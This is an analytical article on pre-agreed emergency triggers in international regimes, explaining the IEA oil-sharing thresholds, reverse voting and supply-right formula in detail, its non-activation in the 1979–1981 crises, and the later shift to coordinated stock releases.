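# Pre-agreed emergency triggers in international regimes, from IEA oil sharing to WHO emergency declarations, and whether AI triggers could be specified

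## What is a pre-agreed emergency trigger?

A pre-agreed emergency trigger is a condition, settled in advance by the parties to a rule, that activates stronger obligations or powers when it is met. Members of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries founded in 1974, promised to cut consumption and share oil if supplies fell by a stated percentage. Other international provisions take effect when the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, declares a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would similarly require stricter safeguards once a system reached a stated level of ability or caused a serious enough incident.

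Stock exchanges use pre-agreed emergency triggers. US exchanges can halt trading when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 and 20 per cent, according to the US government's investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. They had to halt trading on 9 March 2020, and did not need to debate that morning whether the market was in crisis because they had settled years earlier what would count as one.

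At the international level, Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter gives the Security Council extraordinary powers when peace is at risk. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, counts the Council among the few international organisations whose written rules resemble the emergency clauses that almost every national constitution now contains.

### The six parts

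Any trigger breaks down into six parts, and the two examples differ on each of them.

- The indicator is what somebody watches. For the exchanges it is the day's fall in the index; for the Security Council it is the state of international peace.
- The threshold is the level at which the indicator counts as an emergency. The exchanges use three percentages. Article 39 of the Charter names a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and gives no measure for any of them.
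- The finding is the official determination that the condition holds. On the exchanges this is arithmetic. The Council has to make the finding itself.
- The decision rule governs what follows the finding. A trading halt follows at once. In the Council, nine of the fifteen members must vote in favour and none of the five permanent members may veto.
- The obligations or powers are what the trigger activates. The exchanges stop trading in shares, options and futures together. The Council can order sanctions under Article 41 and military action under Article 42.
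- The end is the way the emergency stops. After a 7 per cent fall the exchanges reopen in 15 minutes, and after 3:25 p.m. a fall of that size causes no halt at all, as a legal summary on JD Supra sets out. Council sanctions last until the Council votes again, unless the original resolution contains an expiry date, so a single veto can keep them alive.

Drafters tend to give the least attention to how an emergency response ends. The IEA's founding treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), as amended, has eleven articles on activation and two on deactivation. Counting articles is a crude measure, but the imbalance is understandable because governments negotiating after an oil embargo worry more about the next shortage than about how to end the response to it.

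A trigger also depends on duties that apply in ordinary times. The treaty requires each IEA member to hold emergency reserves, at first equal to 60 days of its net oil imports and later to 90. Without those reserves, members would have much less to release or share once the trigger took effect.

### Automatic and declaratory triggers

An automatic trigger takes effect once someone finds that a stated condition holds, unless someone else stops it. A declaratory trigger takes effect only when a named person or body decides to declare an emergency. The circuit breaker is about as automatic as a trigger gets. Chapter VII of the UN Charter is close to purely declaratory, since the same fifteen governments on the Security Council decide whether there is a threat and what to do about it.

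Most real triggers combine preset rules with human judgment. The IEA's trigger has a numerical threshold, but officials must find that it has been met, and members can then block the measures by a reverse vote, in which the measures take effect unless a stated majority votes against them. The WHO's trigger is a declaration by the Director-General, who must first apply written criteria and hear a committee of experts.

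Even a scheme that its designers call automatic can contain a good deal of judgement. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) proposed one for disaster relief, with Red Cross pilots in Uganda and Togo. When the forecast probability of a flood passes a threshold, a fund pays for actions chosen beforehand, such as buying water purification tablets. A written procedure names the forecast, the action, the cost and the person responsible, who must act every time the alert comes. Disaster managers exercise their judgement before any alert, when they decide which actions are worth taking at which probability, and staff who know the region review and adjust those choices.

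A trial of extreme rainfall warnings in England and Wales in 2008–2009 shows why it matters that a trigger names an action and a person. The system supplied an indicator, a threshold and a finding, but left each recipient to decide what to do. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues report that 86 per cent of the emergency responders who received the warnings called them useful, but only 59 per cent took any action. Many were still working out their internal plans.

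### Why states bind themselves beforehand

The plainest reason to agree a trigger in advance is speed. The 2011 famine in southern Somalia followed eleven months of early warnings, including a specific famine warning three months ahead. During several months of urgent warnings, donors funded only 47 per cent of the humanitarian appeal. Within two months of the famine declaration, funding passed the original request, but by then conditions had worsened so much that the agencies nearly doubled the amount they were asking for. Donors had the information throughout but had made no prior commitment to act on it.

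Agreeing early also reduces bargaining during a crisis. Before an oil embargo or an epidemic, no government can be sure whether it will need help, so each has some interest in a fair rule. Once the crisis begins, each government knows its own position and argues for terms that suit it.

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in trade agreements, which often contain escape clauses. An escape clause lets a government temporarily set aside an obligation, for instance by raising a tariff when a surge of imports threatens a domestic industry. *The optimal design of international trade institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models governments that repeatedly set trade barriers without knowing how much political pressure either side will face next. In the model, agreements with an escape clause are easier to reach and last longer, provided that using the clause carries a penalty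 negotiated beforehand. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement loses its value, but if it is too high, a government under severe pressure may abandon the agreement.

Escape clauses are only partly comparable to emergency triggers. An escape clause frees a government in trouble from a rule, which the government wants, so the practical difficulty, as Pelc frames it in *Making and bending international rules*, is to permit flexibility while preventing abuse. An emergency trigger usually requires a government to do something it would rather avoid, such as rationing fuel or giving up oil it has already bought. Governments are therefore likely to overuse escape clauses and underuse triggers.

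The remaining reason is political cover. A minister who orders unpopular measures on her own judgement is blamed if the danger fades. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues describe a fear of such blame among relief officials, many of whom will not act on a warning unless they are certain that the disaster will happen. A rule that requires action at a stated threshold shifts part of the blame from the official to the rule.

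### Why they hesitate

Governments worry, with some reason, about losing control of the international organisations they create. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that these organisations' emergency powers tend to become permanent. During the SARS epidemic of 2002–2003, the WHO issued travel warnings against affected regions without prior authority, and its members later wrote many of the new powers into its health regulations. But in a later piece for E-International Relations, *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, he points out that the backlash against the WHO's handling of the 2009–2010 swine flu pandemic led to several restrictions on its authority.

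The WHO had no written emergency power to issue its SARS warnings, but it issued them anyway. The European Central Bank did something similar after 2010, when it began to act as lender of last resort to euro-area governments, a role that the European Union's treaties had rather explicitly denied it. A government that refuses to agree on a trigger in advance may later face an improvised emergency power with no threshold and no agreed end. That seems to me the best reply to worries about losing control, though it will not persuade a government that expects to have the most influence over the improvised measures. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that such a government has little to fear, because organisations rarely take emergency measures that their most powerful members oppose. His argument rests largely on theory, and he chose his cases to show that such powers exist, not to test when organisations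 fail to use them.

The other worry is that whoever writes a threshold has to guess what the next emergency will look like, and a number that fits one hazard may be useless for another. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues warn that procedures developed for one area are unlikely to be useful elsewhere, and they expect to keep revising their thresholds. A relief agency can make such revisions quickly, but states that have fixed a number in a treaty may need years, which is one reason negotiators often prefer to leave a named official some discretion.

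### False alarms and misses

A trigger can fail by activating when there is no emergency (a false alarm) or by not activating when there is one (a miss). Lowering the threshold for a given indicator reduces misses but increases false alarms, so somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each miss avoided.

Suppose that a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, each counted as the extra cost compared with having made the right choice, and let p be the probability that the emergency is real. Activating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the cost of a false alarm arises only if there is no emergency. Waiting has an expected cost of p × M. Activation is the cheaper course when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

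p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is a probability of 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. At that probability, 21 activations would on average include one real emergency and 20 false alarms, and the false alarms would together do as much harm as missing the emergency. Doctors use the same rule. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) explains that a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 per cent or more is treating a missed cancer as four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

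A threshold of 4.8 per cent sounds reckless to most people who have to act on warnings. British emergency responders said they could do little more than raise awareness unless at least 70 per cent of alerts proved correct. Flooding followed 9 of 36 advisories (25 per cent) in the areas researchers checked.

The responders have a point, because the formula treats each decision in isolation, while in practice people remember the last false alarm. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, illustrated this with Aesop's shepherd boy. They put the cost of turning out six villagers for an hour at $60 and the loss of three sheep at $600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10 per cent likely. Up to nine in ten of his cries may then be false, but the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

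Roulston and Smith then assume that compliance falls as false alarms rise. In their simplest version, where every forecast probability is equally common and responding costs very little, the best threshold climbs from near zero to about 58 per cent. That is close to the 60 per cent that the UK's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. The result depends heavily on the assumed link between false alarms and compliance, which they call poorly understood. A higher threshold also helps less when events are rare. It cut expected costs by less than 5 per cent where confident forecasts were uncommon and people were very intolerant of false alarms. International emergencies are rare, and confident forecasts of them are rarer, so on this model a high threshold would help little once governments had stopped believing in a trigger.

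Evidence on how people respond to false alarms is mixed. The review *Behavioral Fatigue* cites many reports of people dying in wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides because they ignored an evacuation order after several false ones. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a University College London briefing note, distinguishes single false alarms from repeated ones and reports that a single one usually does not reduce response to the next warning if the public understands why it happened. Explaining a false alarm may therefore do more to keep people responding to a trigger than raising its threshold would.

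When a miss would be catastrophic, a trigger can be worth using even if it produces many false alarms. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) applied a forecasting model retrospectively to the Japanese volcano Ontake, where an eruption in 2014 killed 63 people. Closing the summit whenever the model issued an alert would have meant 40 false alarms and cut losses by about 90 per cent. This estimate is based on one eruption and assumes that hikers would have kept obeying the closures. Closing a trail also costs much less than rationing fuel or restricting travel across dozens of countries. The threshold rises as F grows, reaching 20 per cent at F = 5 and M = 20. Many schemes therefore have several levels, with low-cost measures at a low probability and expensive ones only at a higher probability. The British rainfall alerts had three levels,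 at 10, 20 and 40 per cent.

The formula uses a single F and a single M, but the government harmed by a false alarm is often not the one that would be harmed by a miss. A country that reports an outbreak loses trade and tourism at once, while much of the benefit goes to its neighbours. Governments can therefore apply the rule correctly to their own losses and still arrive at different thresholds.

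### The main cases

The international triggers below differ in who makes the finding and in how much follows from it.

| Case | Indicator | Threshold | Finding | Decision rule | What it activates | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA oil sharing | Oil supply to members | Shortfall of 7 per cent | IEA Secretariat | Takes effect unless members vote against it | Demand cuts, use of reserves, oil allocation | Secretariat finds that the shortfall has eased, or members vote |
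| WHO health emergency (PHEIC) | Disease outbreak or other health event | Written criteria, no number | Director-General, after expert advice | Director-General declares | Non-binding recommendations to states | Director-General ends it |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | Iran's compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal | "Significant non-performance", no number | A state party to the deal that complains | Sanctions return after 30 days unless the Security Council votes otherwise | Earlier UN sanctions | New Council resolution |
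| Index-based disaster insurance | Measured wind, rain or earthquake | Figure in the contract | Independent calculation | Automatic | Cash payment | Payment, or expiry of the policy |
| Fisheries harvest rules | Estimated size of a fish stock | Stated minimum | Scientific assessors | Formula, often subject to a vote | Lower catch limits | Stock recovers |
| Famine classification | Hunger, child malnutrition and deaths | A figure for each | Expert review | Experts publish the classification | No legal duty; pressure on donors | A later assessment finds lower figures |

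## How was the IEA's oil-sharing trigger meant to work?

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and an alliance led by Egypt and Syria, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands, which they accused of backing Israel. By January 1974 the price of crude oil had roughly quadrupled. The main industrial importers could negotiate a joint response in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to which they belonged, but it acted only by unanimity. According to the IEA's official history of its first twenty years, opposition from any member would have made an effective response impossible.

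The IEA considers the voting rule a smaller problem than the "optimistic-passive" approach governments had taken before the embargo. They had let imports of cheap Middle Eastern oil climb, spent little on alternatives and learned little about how the oil market worked. So the sixteen countries that signed the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* on 18 November 1974 also promised to hold reserves, pool market data and reduce their dependence on imports over the long run. Étienne Davignon, the Belgian diplomat who chaired the negotiations, called the emergency measures "a sort of insurance policy against supply difficulties".

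France belonged to the OECD but stayed out of the agreement until 1992. Under a unanimity rule, France alone could have blocked a joint response. The signatories avoided this by setting up a new agency that no OECD country had to join, and by adopting a reverse vote, in which objectors needed a large majority to stop a response. The IEA calls the resulting scheme the Emergency Sharing System.

### What members owe before an emergency

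The Governing Board, on which every member government sits, raised the reserve requirement in Article 2 from 60 days of net imports to 70 in mid-1976 and then in steps to 90 on 1 January 1980. Under an annex, oil in refinery tanks, barges and tank bottoms counts toward the requirement, but oil in pipelines, service stations, military depots and tankers at sea does not. Members then subtract 10 per cent for oil that nobody could extract even in the worst emergency. The treaty also allows governments to meet the requirement with spare production capacity or the ability to switch to other fuels, but up to 1994 members had used only oil stocks.

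Because the commitment is measured in days of net imports, a country that exports more oil than it imports has no commitment. This affects how the treaty divides up a shortage.

Article 5 requires each member to have a programme ready at all times for cutting oil consumption. Governments choose the measures, and the IEA's examples range from lower speed limits and cooler offices to fuel rationing. The agency acknowledges that governments disagree on which measures should count. National plans can include both publicity campaigns and rationing schemes, which are unlikely to save the same amount of fuel. Article 16 weakens the duty further by letting a member draw on reserves above its 90-day commitment instead of cutting demand.

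### The thresholds

The treaty contains four triggers:

| Trigger | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The group loses oil supplies equal to at least 7 per cent of its consumption | Every member cuts consumption by 7 per cent, and members share the available oil |
| Article 14 | The group loses at least 12 per cent | Every member cuts consumption by 10 per cent, and members share the available oil |
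| Article 15 | Members' obligations to draw on reserves add up to half of the reserves they must hold | The Governing Board decides on further measures |
| Article 17 | One country's consumption falls by more than 7 per cent because it has lost supplies | That country bears the first 7 per cent, and the others make up the rest |

The percentages are of average daily consumption in a base period, the most recent four quarters for which the agency has had time to collect data. The base period stays fixed while the measures are in force. Otherwise a year of rationing would lower the baseline and make the shortage seem to disappear.

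Article 13 requires every member to cut its consumption by 7 per cent if the group loses 7 per cent of its supplies, but requires nothing if the loss is 6.9 per cent. A small disagreement about the size of a shortage can therefore decide whether dozens of countries have to restrict fuel use.

The IEA calls Article 17 the selective trigger. Suppose a country uses 1 million barrels a day and loses 100,000. It goes without the first 70,000 and may claim the other 30,000. The remaining members supply those 30,000 barrels in proportion to their consumption, so a member that accounts for a tenth of their combined consumption must provide 3,000 barrels a day. Each member may choose how to obtain its share. This trigger protects a country that producers single out for an embargo, as they did the Netherlands, even when the group as a whole has plenty of oil.

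### The finding and the clock

The agency's staff, the Secretariat, decides whether a threshold has been crossed. Article 19 requires it to make a finding when a shortage on that scale has occurred or "can reasonably be expected to occur", and to estimate the loss for each country and for the group. The founders wanted this to be a technical decision in the first instance, and the IEA describes the delegation of such a decision to staff as a significant innovation among international organisations. Governments then have a limited time to object:

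1. Within 48 hours of the finding, the Management Committee, made up of senior officials from the member governments, meets to check the data.
2. Within another 48 hours, the committee reports to the Governing Board.
3. Within another 48 hours, the Board meets.
4. Within another 48 hours, the Board may vote to stop the measures, activate only part of them or change the deadline.
5. If it does not, members have 15 days to put the measures into effect.

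These steps add up to 23 days. The IEA gives the total as 24, perhaps by counting the day of the finding, and treats it as the slowest case. Under Article 22, the Board could start emergency measures on the first day if every member agreed. Oil would reach the countries that needed it some weeks later, since tankers have to change course and refineries adjust.

Under Article 19, the measures go ahead even if the Board cannot agree, whereas in the OECD in 1973 a failure to agree meant that nothing happened.

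The agreement also provides for cases where the Secretariat hesitates. Under Article 21, any member may request a finding. If the Secretariat has not made one within 72 hours, the member can take its case to the Management Committee and from there to the Governing Board, which can itself find that the conditions hold. On this route, however, oil sharing needs a majority of the Board to vote for it, whereas after a Secretariat finding it could go ahead by default.

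The same default applies when an emergency ends. The Secretariat repeats its calculation every month, and when the shortage drops below the threshold, it makes a new finding that ends the measures unless the Board votes to keep them. This procedure takes up to nine days. Without such a finding, the Board can end the measures only with the same large majority it would have needed to block them at the outset.

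### Who can stop it

Each member has three general votes, whatever its size, plus consumption votes that reflect its share of oil consumption. Luxembourg has no consumption votes and the United States has 42. *Overeenkomst inzake een Internationaal Energieprogramma* (2022), published in the Dutch government's treaty gazette, Tractatenblad, gives the table that applied from 20 February 2022. It lists 30 countries with 90 general votes and 100 consumption votes, 190 in total.

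Stopping a group activation under Article 13 or 14 takes 60 per cent of the combined votes, which is 114, and also 68 of the 90 general votes. Since every country has three general votes, 68 means 23 countries. The general votes protect small members and the combined votes protect large consumers:

- Any eight countries can keep the measures alive, because the other 22 have only 66 general votes. The eight smallest consumers could do it.
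- Four large consumers can also keep them alive. The United States, Japan, Germany and France hold 81 combined votes, which leaves the rest with 109.
- No single country can force activation or prevent it. The United States has 45 combined votes, less than a quarter of the total.

The 20 European Union members in the table cannot block activation by themselves either, since they have 60 general votes, but they can easily prevent others from blocking it. The IEA reached the same conclusion about the smaller EU membership of 1994.

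Blocking the selective trigger is harder still. To refuse help to a single country, the Board needs 81 general votes, which means 27 of the 30 members, and consumption votes do not count. A country under embargo can therefore prevent a refusal if just three other members side with it.

The Secretariat's finding can decide the outcome when the four large consumers disagree with the other 26 countries, which have only 109 combined votes. After a finding, the four can insist on activation. Without one, activation takes an ordinary majority, which requires 60 per cent of the combined votes and half of the general votes cast, so the four can prevent it. The finding therefore determines which side has to build a coalition, and a government that expects to lose from oil sharing has a strong reason to argue with the Secretariat before it reports.

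Two further rules make a refusal hard to sustain. If a shortage passes the 12 per cent threshold as well as the 7 per cent one, the Board has to vote on each set of measures separately, starting with the heavier, so governments that defeat the 10 per cent cut still face a vote on the 7 per cent cut. The Board can also reverse a refusal at any time by an ordinary majority.

The number of general votes needed to stop a group activation changes whenever a country joins, but it has stayed at about three quarters of the total. It was 50 of 66 after Finland and France joined in 1992, 57 of 75 after South Korea joined in 2002 and 68 of 90 after Lithuania joined in 2022. Latvia became the 31st party to the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* in November 2024, though the IEA (2024) counts it as the 32nd member because Norway takes part under a separate arrangement. If Latvia's accession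 followed the earlier pattern, stopping an activation now takes about 70 of 93 general votes, or 24 countries. Ministers invited Colombia to join in February 2026 (IEA 2026), and its accession would change the numbers again.

### Dividing the oil

Once a group trigger takes effect, Article 7 gives every member a supply right, which is the amount of oil it may have from production and imports while the emergency lasts. The formula is:

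Supply right = permissible consumption − reserve drawdown obligation

Permissible consumption is what the country may use after the compulsory cut. The reserve drawdown obligation is the amount the country should take from its own stocks, which the Secretariat calculates by multiplying the group's remaining shortage by the country's share of members' total required reserves.

Take a group that normally consumes 40 million barrels a day and whose supply falls to 36 million. The loss is 10 per cent, so Article 13 applies and everyone cuts consumption by 7 per cent. Permissible consumption for the group is 37.2 million, which still exceeds supply by 1.2 million, and that amount comes from reserves. Country X normally consumes 5 million barrels a day, owes 20 per cent of the group's reserves and can obtain 3.9 million from its own production and imports. In millions of barrels a day:

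| | Country X | All other members | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 5.00 | 35.00 | 40.00 |
| Permissible consumption (93 per cent) | 4.65 | 32.55 | 37.20 |
| Reserve drawdown obligation | 0.24 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| Supply right | 4.41 | 31.59 | 36.00 |
| Oil available | 3.90 | 32.10 | 36.00 |
| Claim (+) or debt (−) | +0.51 | −0.51 | 0.00 |

Country X has lost 22 per cent of its oil. It may claim 510,000 barrels a day, which the other countries must supply between them. With its own reserves added, X consumes 7 per cent less than usual, the same reduction as the others. Davignon described the principle as equal sacrifice.

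The formula also partly serves as a penalty, which the treaty otherwise lacks. The Secretariat calculates each supply right as if the country had cut its demand and held its reserves as promised. If X ignored the rules and kept consuming 5 million barrels a day, its claim would remain 510,000, and it would have to draw 590,000 a day from its stocks instead of 240,000. If it had not built up those stocks, it would have to do without that oil. A government that saves more oil than required keeps the benefit, because the extra savings do not reduce its claim.

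This discipline works on countries that need oil, but much less on a country that owes oil and refuses to deliver, because that country already has more than the formula allows. Net exporters are the extreme case. They have no reserve commitment and therefore no drawdown obligation, so their supply right equals their permissible consumption and they owe any oil beyond that, although the treaty lets them maintain exports to non-members. With countries that owe oil, the IEA relies on self-interest, arguing that a country that defaults risks wrecking a system it may need later. That argument probably persuades only governments that expect to be short of oil one day.

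The size of the loss also changes how the burden is split between consumers and reserves. At a loss of 7 per cent, the compulsory cut covers the whole shortage and reserves stay untouched. Just below 12 per cent, the example group would be drawing almost 2 million barrels a day from reserves. At 12 per cent, the compulsory cut rises to 10 per cent and the draw falls to 0.8 million, so consumers carry more of the shortage and the reserves last longer.

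Article 15 comes into play only after a very long or very large disruption. Suppose the example group's net imports are 25 million barrels a day, which makes its 90-day commitment 2.25 billion barrels. At 1.2 million barrels a day, the drawdown obligations would take more than two and a half years to reach half of that commitment. If the group lost a quarter of its supplies, the draw would be 6 million barrels a day and would reach the halfway point after about six months. Article 15 is the only trigger that governments have to vote for. The Board must agree on the next measures by the same special majority that it needs to stop a group activation, so a deadlock leaves the existing cuts in place and adds no new measures.

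Governments must share oil under this system, but companies own most of it and run the tankers. The IEA planned to redistribute the oil in three stages. Companies would first reroute cargoes voluntarily, knowing which countries were short. The agency would then ask for specific offers and match suppliers with receivers. If that was not enough, governments would agree on further measures, which could include direct orders to companies. Article 10 bases the price on comparable commercial deals, so the system was never meant to protect countries from high prices, only to give those with a claim the right to buy scarce oil at the going rate.

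### Where judgement enters

The Secretariat usually has to estimate whether a shortage will reach the 7 per cent threshold before the shortage arrives, whereas a stock exchange's circuit breaker responds to a price that has already fallen. Tankers that left port before a war broke out keep arriving for weeks. If the agency waited until the loss appeared in its statistics, it would lose much of the benefit of acting early, so the drafters added "can reasonably be expected".

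The treaty attaches no probability to those words. It also sets no time horizon or minimum duration, so the Secretariat has to decide whether a loss that may last only two weeks should count. Analysts who agreed on every fact about the oil market could still disagree about whether the trigger had been met.

The Secretariat's figure for normal supplies is firmer than its figure for disrupted supplies. It calculates normal supplies largely mechanically, from the monthly statistics that governments send it. For disrupted supplies it prefers detailed returns from governments and oil companies, but early in a crisis it may not have them. Without them, it starts from the latest industry forecast, estimates how much oil the world has lost, and assumes that IEA members lose the same proportion. It bases the world estimate on company reports, government information and diplomatic channels.

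Whether the trigger is met can depend on a single estimate. Suppose the world expects to have 60 million barrels a day, of which the group would receive its usual 40 million, and a war removes 5 million. If the Secretariat expects other producers to replace 500,000 barrels from spare capacity, the net loss is 7.5 per cent and the trigger is met. If it expects them to replace 1 million, the loss is 6.7 per cent and Article 13 does not apply. The calculation also assumes that the group's supply falls in proportion to the world's, which is doubtful in an embargo, when producers choose whom to cut off.

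Comparing the forecast with past consumption creates another distortion. In the example group, the trigger requires supplies to fall to 37.2 million barrels a day. If a recession had lowered the forecast to 39 million, a disruption of 1.8 million would be enough. If demand were growing and the forecast stood at 41 million, it would take a disruption of 3.8 million. A correctly calculated finding could therefore depend a good deal on the business cycle, and the agency later narrowed the kinds of shortfall that count.

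The IEA defends leaving these judgements to the Secretariat on the ground that its staff are politically neutral. They are better placed to be neutral than ministers whose countries stand to gain or lose oil. But the Governing Board appoints the Executive Director, and the Secretariat must consult the oil companies before it makes a finding. An Executive Director who expects a loss of about 7 per cent knows that a finding would start compulsory cuts in every member country, over the objections of some of the governments to which the Director answers. The Director also knows that a slightly more optimistic estimate of spare capacity would avoid those cuts.

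## Why was oil sharing not activated in the crises from 1979 to 2022?

The IEA never found that its members as a group had lost 7 per cent of their oil supply. Individual countries did lose that much, including Sweden, which asked for help in 1979. Most of the debate about the trigger stems from the 1979 crisis and the changes members made after it.

### The Iranian revolution

Unrest in Iran disrupted oil production during 1978, and exports virtually stopped in December. In March 1979 the Governing Board estimated that supplies could fall about 2 million barrels a day short of demand that year. That was less than 4 per cent of the roughly 52 million barrels a day then used outside the centrally planned economies, or 5 per cent of members' consumption if they bore the whole loss. The 7 per cent trigger would have required members to lose about 2.8 million barrels a day.

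Oil prices rose as if the shortage were far worse. They increased by 160 per cent between December 1978 and December 1980, from about $12 a barrel to more than $30, according to *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress.

With the trigger out of reach, the Board agreed that members would cut oil demand by 2 million barrels a day. It called this a political commitment without legal force and set no figure for any country. According to GAO, members other than the United States and a few others saved an average of only 2.6 per cent by the end of 1979, against a target of 5 per cent. The State Department replied that total savings had reached about 3.5 per cent by the last quarter, though one of its officials had already said in a speech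 that the decision was "not effective". Meanwhile, some members signed contracts with producers at the high prices of the spot market, where traders buy oil for immediate delivery, and the United States subsidised imports of heating oil, which was the kind of scramble the founders had set up the agency to prevent.

### Sweden's request and the Lantzke letter

By March 1979 some members were each more than 7 per cent short of oil, the condition for the selective trigger. In late May Sweden asked the Board to activate it. The IEA describes this as the only formal request for any of the triggers in its first twenty years.

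The Board found too little support for the request, which was enough to stop it because it did not rest on a Secretariat finding. The Board sent the case back to the Secretariat, which attributed the shortage to a severe winter, lower Soviet deliveries, technical problems and Swedish price controls. GAO puts more weight on the controls. According to its account, the Secretariat decided that there was no real emergency and that the shortage would ease if Sweden took steps at home, including raising its price ceilings. Several large oil companies then offered to help, and supplies recovered.

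Sweden would have gained less from activation than the 7 per cent figure suggests. Countries pay the going price for shared oil, and a government that holds its domestic price below that level will struggle to attract cargoes with or without a treaty. Still, the selective trigger as written depends on the size of a country's loss, not on its pricing policy, so a government reading the agreement in 1979 could reasonably have expected a different answer.

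The Board then asked the Executive Director, Ulf Lantzke, which kinds of shortage the drafters had meant to cover. In a letter of 2 June 1980, he included export cuts made for political or economic reasons, and interruptions caused by war, other hostile acts or major natural disasters. He excluded normal market fluctuations, the industry's ordinary operating difficulties, strikes, and shortages that would soon end by themselves. The Board added the letter to its emergency manual, narrowing the trigger without amending the treaty.

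Sweden's case would probably have failed this test on several grounds. The exclusion of strikes is hard to apply to the 1979 crisis, because strikes by Iranian oil workers helped to start it. A lawyer could have called those stoppages either strikes, which do not count, or politically motivated export cuts, which do.

### The Iran–Iraq war

When Iraq and Iran went to war in September 1980, the market lost about 3 million barrels a day from Iraq and 1 million from Iran. That was nearly 8 per cent of the 1978 level of 52 million barrels a day. But the trigger depends on the net loss, and other producers raised their output. Members' stocks were high and their consumption had fallen. The IEA maintains that the group's loss never approached the 7 per cent trigger from 1979 to 1981.

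Members were quicker this time. In October they agreed to cover the gap from stocks and to urge companies not to make abnormal spot-market purchases. In December, with spot prices around $40, ministers in effect waived the 90-day reserve requirement and asked the Executive Director to find countries running short and help arrange supplies for them. They said openly that one purpose was to keep any member from being able to claim the selective trigger, which they considered cumbersome and costly. GAO called the result an informal sharing system that could replace the treaty's own.

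The crisis was over by January 1981, although the war continued. How much credit the agency deserves is uncertain. Daniel Badger and Robert Belgrave, whose 1982 study the IEA quotes at length, thought the companies would probably have drawn down their stocks anyway, because their tanks were full, business was slack and interest rates made storage expensive. But they credited governments with staying out of the bidding and signalling that companies could use the compulsory reserves.

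### What the auditors found

GAO doubted that the Emergency Sharing System would have worked if the trigger had been reached. Its strongest evidence was that, between March 1979 and April 1980, forecasts in the monthly reports to the IEA overstated available supplies by 4.2 per cent on average, and by as much as 9.5 per cent.

An error of that size could hide a loss that meets the 7 per cent threshold. Suppose the group normally uses 100 barrels and has only 93. If the reports overstate supply by 4.2 per cent, the Secretariat counts 96.9, a loss of 3.1 per cent. The true loss would have to reach almost 11 per cent before the reports showed 7. GAO concluded that in early 1979 nobody could have made a trigger decision with firm assurance, and that extra oil from Saudi Arabia and other producers had made the decision unnecessary.

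The errors arose because tankers changed destination at sea, government offices used different definitions, and some oil was counted twice. In October 1979 the IEA judged the errors "too large to allow meaningful reallocations in an emergency". It later described a margin of error of 2 to 3 per cent as acceptable.

Most of the figures came from 47 oil companies that handled about 80 per cent of members' supplies. Competitors who discuss each other's cargoes risk prosecution under American antitrust law, so in 1975 Congress gave companies a legal defence for work on IEA data and oil allocation. That defence was due to expire in June 1979, in the middle of the crisis, and Congress extended it four times, once for only a month. During a test of the sharing system in late 1980, the US government sent 20 antitrust monitors, with four or five present at any one time. Members of the industry's advisory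 board complained that their working groups could not meet without a monitor. GAO nevertheless preferred this supervision to letting the companies divide up scarce oil by themselves, as they had in 1973.

The treaty also does not define the "comparable commercial transactions" that set the price of shared oil. In July 1980 the IEA set up a centre to arbitrate disputes, but companies could decline to use it and it had no power over disputes between governments. Under US Energy Department rules, an American company did not have to deliver oil unless the buyer had first accepted arbitration. If a buyer refused, perhaps because of its own government's price ceiling, the United States could therefore be in breach of its obligation.

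The auditors also found that usable reserves were smaller than reported. The United States reported stocks worth 154 days of net imports at the start of 1980, but companies needed much of that oil to keep pipelines and refineries running. An earlier study by the National Petroleum Council, an industry body that advises the government, had counted only 23 of 153 reported days as true reserves. IEA officials told GAO that the broad definition of reserves was a political compromise.

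The US Energy and Justice Departments defended the system, arguing that the 1980 test had shown it to be workable. A British minister told Parliament that the Governing Board had reached the same conclusion (Hansard, 1981). But the test used old data, moved no oil and left out prices, so it could not resolve GAO's main objections. In 1985, GAO still listed price disputes and unreliable data among the system's problems.

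### Replacing the threshold with a meeting

Members concluded from the 1979 crisis that a supply loss well below 7 per cent could do serious economic damage. In December 1981 they agreed that the Board must meet promptly whenever a smaller disruption threatened such damage. On 11 July 1984 they went further and adopted the Co-ordinated Emergency Response Measures (CERM).

CERM has no numerical threshold. The chairman of the Governing Board decides whether there is, or soon will be, a "significant net loss of world oil supplies", and calls a meeting. Governments consult on how much oil to release, for how long and from which countries, and each then makes its own decision. Every member must contribute, but a country with small stocks may cut demand or switch fuels instead.

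Releasing stocks was practical because it adds oil to the market at once, may calm buyers who fear the crisis will worsen, and uses oil that governments have already paid for. By 1984 governments also controlled far larger stocks than they had ten years earlier. Members did not think they could decide the timing or size of a release before they knew what kind of crisis they faced.

The United States had its own reasons for pressing the change. GAO calculated that the treaty formula would require the country to give up oil in most disruptions, other than an embargo aimed at the United States itself. The State Department disputed this for some cases. In June 1981 the new Reagan administration told other countries' ministers that it wanted to rely first on markets and stock releases and keep the Emergency Sharing System as a last resort. The US Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and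 Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998) says that American urging led to both the 1984 decision and another in 1995.

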